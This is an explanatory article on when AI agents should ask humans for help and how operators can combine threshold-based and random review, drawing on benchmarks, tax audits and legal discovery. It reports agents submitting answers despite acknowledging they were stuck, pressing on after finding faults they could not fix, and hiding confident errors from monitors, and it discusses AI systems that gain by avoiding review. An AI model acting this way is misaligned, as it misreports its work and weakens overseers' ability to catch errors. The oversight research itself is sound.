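A screening AI receives a complete mammogram, but a programming agent may have to discover halfway through a task that it lacks information. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary details removed, made vague or contradicted. One database task, for example, asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated human, a language model that reveals a detail only if the question targets it.

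The models solved 75–89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the details, but 4–24% when they had to judge for themselves when to ask. The models followed neither a set threshold nor a designed randomized rule, and Elfeki and colleagues did not test one.

To measure how well an agent asks, they combine precision P, the share of its questions that target a real gap, with recall R, the share of gaps it asks about:

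Ask-F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

An agent that asks 50 questions, of which only four are relevant, and finds four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so asking about everything results in a low score.

The table gives results for database tasks first and software tasks second, from an updated version of the paper by Elfeki and colleagues.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it must ask | Gaps asked about | Relevant questions |
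|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86%, 67% | 5%, 2% | 14%, 24% | 55%, 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86%, 67% | 17%, 1% | 23%, 27% | 54%, 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89%, 85% | 35%, 5% | 59%, 36% | 36%, 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91%, 69% | 39%, 9% | 61%, 35% | 54%, 26% |

An agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task, so the scoring magnifies the effect of missed questions. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts.

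The failures suggest that a threshold on uncertainty would help some models more than others. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing a gap in what they knew, so their uncertainty might never have reached a threshold. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures on database tasks, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A rule that forced it to ask a human at that point could have helped.

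The rule also has to apply throughout the task, because a single check before work begins would miss most gaps. In the database task, Claude asked about 61% of the gaps when it could see the database but 11% when it could see only the task description.

Agents can also persist after they have found an obstacle. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with faults they could not fix. Without a tool for escalating to a human, the agents collected enough evidence of the fault in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average, but often kept working. With the tool, two GPT-5.6 models made between 1.6 and 4.2 further calls, down from 10 or 11. The Qwen3-Coder models largely ignored it. The tool also risked making agents give up too early on faults they could have fixed. The study compared agents with and without the tool, but did not test random escalation.

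### Training agents to ask

Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for asking useful questions. Each relevant question added 0.3 points, each irrelevant or repeated one subtracted 0.1, and a final reward depended on the share of gaps the model had found. According to Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other. Each test used only 30 held-out tasks, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

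Instructions can have a large effect too. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tuned the instructions for two commercial coding agents. The share of tasks solved rose from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex and from 3% to 15% for Claude Code. Codex's average number of questions also rose, from 0.5 to 4.7, so much of its gain may come from asking more often rather than from choosing better moments to ask. A test that kept the number of questions fixed could separate these two effects.

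Newer models do much better on the benchmark. As of December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder scores 79.7 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. The leaderboard does not state which measure these scores use, and the accompanying text lists a combined success rate of 24% for Opus 4.6, so the scores are not directly comparable with the original results. Even so, the early failures are clearly no longer typical of the best models.

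### What threshold do language models apply?

An operator who lets a language model decide when to ask a human gets whatever threshold the model applies. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured this threshold in eight models. The tasks included predicting hotel cancellations, loan approvals and which comments people would label as toxic.

They say a model should apply Chow's rule for a perfect reviewer, written in terms of the model's chance of being right. The model should ask a human when that chance is below 1 − c_l/c_w, where c_l is the cost of the human's time and c_w is the cost of a wrong action. If an error costs four times as much as a request, the threshold is 75%.

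For each case, the researchers told the model how accurate a simple prediction rule was on similar cases. They estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below uses a rearranged version of the formula to show how serious an error would have to be to justify that threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
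|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 requests |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 requests |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 requests |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 requests |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 requests |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 requests |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

On the fitted line, a model with a threshold above 100% would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Models from the same company can differ widely, so an operator who replaces GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could see far fewer escalations without changing any instructions.

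None of these models applied a sharp threshold. Their escalation rates mostly fell gradually as the stated accuracy rose, though some increased over parts of the range. To an operator, this looks like a randomized rule with unknown probabilities, although the models may also have responded to other details of the cases.

When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for a request, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking 64.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin. Stating the penalties and allowing more reasoning raised its score to 87.1%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the two changes together raised the score from 62.0% to 78.8%, but neither helped much alone.

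Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost calculation brought its share of right choices close to 100%, including on a kind of task it had not trained on, but only when it was given the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the same cost ratio it made the right choice only 48–68% of the time. An operator who can measure accuracy on similar cases could do the same calculation in ordinary code.

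### Uncertainty and chance at equal cost

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares an uncertainty rule with random handoffs. A small model starts each of 262 tasks on a desktop computer and can hand control to Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model. The system compares the small model's internal activity with records of its past successes and failures. It hands over control, at the start or after any action, if the activity looks too much like the failures.

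The random rule hands over the same share of tasks, chosen with equal probability. Its results are averages over 10,000 random selections.

| Small model | Share handed over | Solved with random handoffs | Solved with LEASH | Lead at equal handoff rate | Lead at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 45% | 60.0% | 67.2% | 7.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64% | 61.7% | 73.7% | 11.9 points | 9.1 points |
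| Nemotron-3 | 43% | 55.4% | 66.0% | 10.6 points | 5.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 63.3% | 69.9% | 6.6 points | 4.6 points |

The two leads differ because LEASH costs 9–26% more than random handoffs at the same rate. One reason is that the small model may have worked on a task before handing it over. An operator could use that extra money to send more tasks to Opus 5 at random. Each additional random handoff adds the same expected cost and success, so the published figures are enough to calculate the last column. For Qwen3.5, the result matches the 9.1 points that Wang and colleagues report.

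Some of the lead comes from what LEASH does after a handoff, rather than from choosing when to ask. It keeps monitoring the stronger model and sometimes makes it reconsider an action. Without this monitoring, the system with Qwen3.5 solved 67.9% of tasks, and its lead at equal cost fell to 3.9 points. A version that checked for uncertainty only after each action, and not at the start, had a lead of 6.6 points. These estimates are imprecise, since four points is about ten tasks out of 262.

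An uncertainty rule may do no better than chance. Wang and colleagues also tested two earlier methods, StepWise and Progress Advantage, with EvoCUA-8B. They solved 58.4% and 63.0% of tasks, respectively. By the same calculation, random handoffs at the same costs would solve about 58.7% and 63.1%.

The timing of handoffs also matters. LEASH solved 64.6% of the tasks it most often handed over, at $0.67 per task. When the researchers shuffled the handoff times, the success rate fell to 60.4% and the cost rose to $0.79. But the random rule is better at keeping to a set share of handoffs. Wang and colleagues set LEASH's thresholds to hand over half of all tasks, and the actual share ranged from 43% to 64%.

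### When the model is confidently wrong

An uncertainty rule loses some of its advantage when the model is confident about its mistakes. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies Bayesian self-escalation, in which a small model updates its estimated chance of success as it writes. It hands over to a stronger model when that chance falls below a threshold, which can change as the answer progresses. At the last step, the threshold is

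q − γ/L,

where q is the stronger model's chance of success, γ the cost of a handoff and L the cost of a wrong answer. With q = 0.9, γ = 0.15 and L = 1, the small model should hand over if its chance of success is below 75%. Earlier in the answer, it can be better to wait for more evidence.

Shaikh simulated a small model that is right 60% of the time and a stronger one that is right 90% of the time, then made a growing share of the small model's failures look like successes. The last column gives the expected accuracy of random handoffs at the same rate.

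| Share of failures that look like successes | Handoff rate | Accuracy with the threshold | Accuracy with random handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47% | 95.2% | 74% |
| 30% | 37% | 85.7% | 71% |

The threshold still does much better overall. But the random rule would hand over 37% of the confidently wrong cases, while the threshold probably hands over only about one in eight. The handoff rate also falls as hidden failures increase, so an operator who watched only the number of requests might think the model had improved.

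The simulation exaggerates the benefit of asking because its stronger model is equally reliable on every case. In a test on 257 real programming tasks, Shaikh found that the stronger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks the small model got wrong. The small model solved 62.3% of tasks alone, and the stronger one solved 80.9%. When a threshold rule handed 37% of tasks to the stronger model, the pair solved 74.7%. Random handoffs at the same rate would solve about 69.2%, or 5.5 points less.

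### The missing comparison with human reviewers

None of these agent studies measures handoffs to real people. A person may do better than a stronger model on tasks that need private knowledge, but may become careless when most requests are unnecessary, as happened with permission prompts. The lead of 4 to 9 points could be larger or smaller with human reviewers.

Researchers could partly compare the two rules without a new trial, using records from screening programs that kept each radiologist's separate verdict. They could calculate how many additional cancers second readings would find in the highest-scoring tenth of examinations and in a random tenth. This works only if the second radiologist did not see the first one's verdict, and in the Swedish trial the second radiologist could see it. The calculation also leaves out any effect of showing readers the score.

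For coding agents, a fair comparison between random and self-chosen timing would need to keep the number of questions equal. Researchers could interrupt an agent at random steps, have it ask its most useful question, and compare the results with those it gets when it chooses when to ask.

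## How can a threshold and random checks share one review budget?

An operator can use most reviews for the cases with the highest scores and the rest for a random draw from all other cases. In the running example, moving 100 of the 500 daily reviews to a random draw means catching about eight fewer errors a day, but it lets the operator find out whether the cases that the AI treats as safe are safe.

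### The combined rule

The operator follows five steps:

1. Send a human every case above the threshold.
2. Send each case below the threshold with a small fixed probability.
3. Record every case's probability of review, along with the AI's answer and the reviewer's.
4. Use inverse-probability weighting to estimate the error rate at each level of the score.
5. Change the score, the threshold or the budget if these estimates differ from what the score predicts.

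*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) shows why the third step matters. The plan was for people to check about 100 of 4,879 documents from which an AI had removed names, race and similar details. Each short document had a 3.84% chance of review and each long one a 0.715% chance, and the draw picked 78 short documents and 25 long ones. In a weighted average, each short document therefore counts as 26 documents and each long one as 140. Without weights, short documents would account for 76% of the average, although they make up only 43% of the collection.

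Some cases can reach a reviewer in two ways. In the running example, the threshold step takes all 100 high-risk cases and a random 300 of the 900 medium-risk ones. The random draw then takes 100 of the remaining 9,600 cases, so each has a 1 in 96 chance. The operator should record a medium-risk case's probability of review as 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/96, or about 34%, whichever step selected it.

### What 100 random reviews cost and what they reveal

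The table shows how different splits of the 500 reviews perform if the AI's error rates are as expected.

| Threshold reviews | Random reviews | Medium-risk cases reviewed | Low-risk cases reviewed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 90 |
| 400 | 100 | 306 | 94 | 82 |
| 250 | 250 | 169 | 231 | 69 |
| 0 | 500 | 45 | 450 | 11.5 |

Now suppose that the low-risk cases really fail 3% of the time instead of 1%. If the operator draws 100 reviews from that group, the chance that they contain at least one error is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95%. But the chance is 63% even if the true rate is 1%, so a single error proves little. Two errors in a day are almost as likely at one rate as at the other:

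| Errors in 100 reviews | Chance if the rate is 1% | Chance if the rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 15% |
| 2 | 18% | 23% |
| 3 | 6% | 23% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 35% |

Six days are enough to tell the two rates apart fairly reliably. In 600 reviews, the operator can expect 6 errors at a rate of 1% and 18 at a rate of 3%. If the operator concludes that the rate is 3% when reviewers find 11 or more errors, and 1% otherwise, the conclusion will be wrong about 4% of the time when the true rate is 1% and about 3% of the time when it is 3%.

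The operator's next step depends on where the errors are. If they are spread evenly over the low-risk group, the threshold should stay where it is, because reviewing a case with a 3% chance of error is still less useful than reviewing one with a 10% chance. However, the AI's overall error rate would be 4.1% instead of 2.3%, which might justify retraining it or hiring more reviewers.

The random checks are more useful if the errors have a common cause. Suppose 450 of the low-risk cases are a new type of refund that the AI gets wrong 41% of the time, while it gets 1% of the others wrong. The low-risk group's average error rate is still 3%. After six days, about 12 of the 18 errors found by the random checks would involve the new type, which should stand out. The operator could then move 300 reviews a day from medium-risk cases to the new type and catch 123 errors instead of 30. The extra 93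 errors caught on the first day are about twice the net number missed over the six days because of the random checks.

### Tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses both kinds of selection. It chooses operational audits, which aim to collect unpaid tax, partly by a risk score. Its National Research Program audits a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax people underreport, and the IRS uses the results to update the formulas for the risk score. TIGTA (2009), the inspector general for US tax administration, reported that audits became more productive when the IRS selected returns with the updated formulas.

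Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether a single selection rule could serve both purposes. They used random audits of returns from 2006 to 2014, so they knew the true result for every return. In each simulated year, a rule could pick 600 of more than 10,000 returns, using 500 pieces of information about each. The results arrived a year late, so every rule began with two years of purely random audits.

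The table shows one of several settings of the paper's own method, adaptive bin sampling. This version assigns 80% of its audits to the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. It draws the rest at random, with a higher chance for riskier returns and a minimum chance for every group. Its estimate uses inverse-probability weighting.

| Selection rule | Tax found | Average bias of the estimate | Typical error of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
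|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from those audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

Audits selected by adaptive bin sampling found about 5% less tax than auditing only the highest predictions, though the confidence intervals overlapped. The method's estimate was almost unbiased, but for a single year it was typically off by a third because it relied on about 120 random audits and used no data from earlier years. The model's estimate was much closer on average but had no guarantee against bias, which Henderson and colleagues consider unacceptable for many public agencies. An estimator like Zrnic and Candès's,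 which corrects a model's predictions with weighted reviews, might reduce the noise without reintroducing bias.

The random audits did not improve the predictions enough to offset their cost. Audits found $41.3 million when 10% of the budget was random, $38.7 million at 20% and $33.1 million at 40%, so each additional tenth spent on random audits reduced the total by $2 million to $3 million. The rule with no random share may have learned enough from its own mistakes and from yearly changes in the returns. It had also started with 1,200 random audits, which a new AI system might not have. Training only on the random audits made the predictions worse, so an operator should train on both kinds of review.

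The IRS now also selects its research audits partly by risk. The program shrank from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 a year, according to *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office. For 2021, the IRS chose 1,500 returns through a random draw that could select any return and another 2,500 for their likely tax change. IRS officials expect the smaller sample to make the estimates less certain. The number of sampled claims for a tax credit for low-income workers has fallen from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500.

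Random audits are also hard to defend politically, because many fall on people who did nothing wrong. The IRS tried three times in the 1990s to repeat an earlier random survey, but each time it failed to win enough support because many people thought the survey was too burdensome.

### Discarded documents and unflagged payments

Lawyers use random checks to find out what a search has missed. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to hand over relevant documents from a collection too large to read, so it uses search terms or software to pick likely ones. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the documents the search discarded. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate. In a dispute described in Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, a court called such a test reasonable and proportional.

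Deal Genius used the test in a patent case with O2COOL. According to the decision published by FindLaw, it sampled 2,397 of 590,706 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. That suggests about 490 relevant documents in the full set, but with only two found, the true number could plausibly be from about 60 to 1,800.

An elusion test can make a search look too good if it covers only documents that nobody read. Suppose a company hands over 8,000 relevant documents and the test estimates that the unread ones contain 500 more, so the company seems to have found 94% of them. If its reviewers also read 1,500 relevant documents and wrongly set them aside, the true share is 80%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents that people have reviewed. The test in the O2COOL case covered some reviewed documents because, according to the law firm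 Sidley, the discards included documents that the company had read and judged irrelevant. An AI operator could similarly have a second person recheck a sample of the threshold reviews.

Banks run a narrower test, called below-the-line testing, on software that flags payments above certain thresholds as possible money laundering. Analysts review a sample of the payments that the software did not flag. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* lists this as one of two standard ways to check a threshold. According to the software vendor Sardine, the sample comes from just below the cutoff, and the bank should lower the threshold if analysts keep finding suspicious cases there.

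Sampling just below the cutoff is an efficient way to make small adjustments to the threshold, but it misses cases that the software wrongly scores very low. In the running example, it would cover medium-risk cases but miss the new type of refund. An operator who wants to tune the threshold closely can sample more heavily just below it, as long as every case farther down keeps some chance of review.

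### How large should the random share be?

When the operator moves a review from the threshold to the random draw, its chance of catching an error falls from the error rate at the threshold to the average rate below it. In the running example, the chance falls from 10% to 1.6%, so the operator catches 8.4 fewer errors per 100 reviews moved. The loss is smaller if the score predicts errors poorly. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) measured how many patient records clinicians had to review to bring a language model's remaining error rate down to 5%. They needed to review 45% of the records with a purpose-built score, 62% with the model's own confidence and 82% with random selection.

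Against this cost, the operator has to weigh how often new faults appear and how much harm they do before someone notices. Let c be the number of errors given up per random review, D the average number of days between faults, and H the number of errors a day that the operator could prevent after finding a fault. Suppose a share r of random reviews reveals an error caused by the fault, and the operator acts after k such errors. With m random reviews a day, finding the fault takes about k/(mr) days, so the average daily loss is

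cm + Hk/(Dmr).

This is lowest when

m = √(Hk/(cDr)).

For the new type of refund, H is 93, c is 0.084 and r is about 0.019. If the operator acts after five errors, the best number of random reviews is about 100 a day when such faults appear once a month, and about 28 a day when they appear once a year. This number grows with the square root of how often faults appear, so faults have to become four times as frequent to justify doubling the random reviews. An operator who can only guess at these inputs can therefore still get a reasonable answer.

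The results also have to arrive in time. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS's projections for 2022 still drew on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016.

If the AI or its vendor gains by avoiding review, the random share may need to be much larger. A 1 in 96 chance of review deters violations only if the agent's loss from being caught is at least 95 times its gain from a violation. If the loss is only 19 times the gain, each of the 9,600 cases below the threshold needs a 5% chance of review. That takes 480 reviews and leaves 20 for the riskiest cases.

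Reviewers' time can matter more than the number of reviews. Auditors in the National Research Program examine a return almost line by line, while operational audits cover specific issues, so one random audit may take as much time as several targeted ones. For refunds, several random checks may fit in the time of one targeted check if safe cases are quick to check.

A very small random share may reveal too little to be useful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question AI developers about work done largely by AI, to see whether the developers understand it. It recommends that some of these audits be random. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 90 audits if 5% would fail and, by the same formula, 459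 if 1% would. At low failure rates, the auditors would therefore rely more on warning signs.

Operators can usually keep the random rate the same for every case below the threshold. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that varying the rate between two groups saves at most 12.9% of human reviews, even when an AI predicts human ratings very well in one group and poorly in the other.

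### When the random share should be zero

Random checks add nothing if the true outcome of every case arrives soon anyway, as with predicted delivery times. If outcomes take six months, the operator may still want random checks in the meantime. Random checks are also pointless if nobody would act on the results, for example because the AI is about to process its final batch. In that case, the operator should use every review to catch errors.

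### Actions that should always go to a human

Some actions should go to a person regardless of their score or the random draw. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) sorts a security agent's actions into three tiers. The agent can look up and summarize information on its own. Medium-impact actions, such as a containment step that staff can reverse, need an analyst's signature. Actions that are severe, hard to reverse or likely to affect customers need approval from a named person, who must record a reason.

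The list of such actions should be short. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends saving approval prompts for consequential actions, to limit approval fatigue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about human monitoring of agents. It cites a 2025 study in which monitoring detected about 15% more problems when people were sent selected cases than when they oversaw everything, at the same low false-alarm rate.

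In the running example, suppose 50 refunds a day always need approval and none of them would otherwise have gone to a human. That leaves 450 reviews for the threshold and the random draw. The random draw should include the actions the agent can take alone. In the security system, the agent assigns each action to a tier, so it could put a dangerous action in the wrong one. Random checks of the lowest tier could reveal such mistakes. If the actions really are reversible, reviewers can check them afterwards, so the agent does not have to wait.
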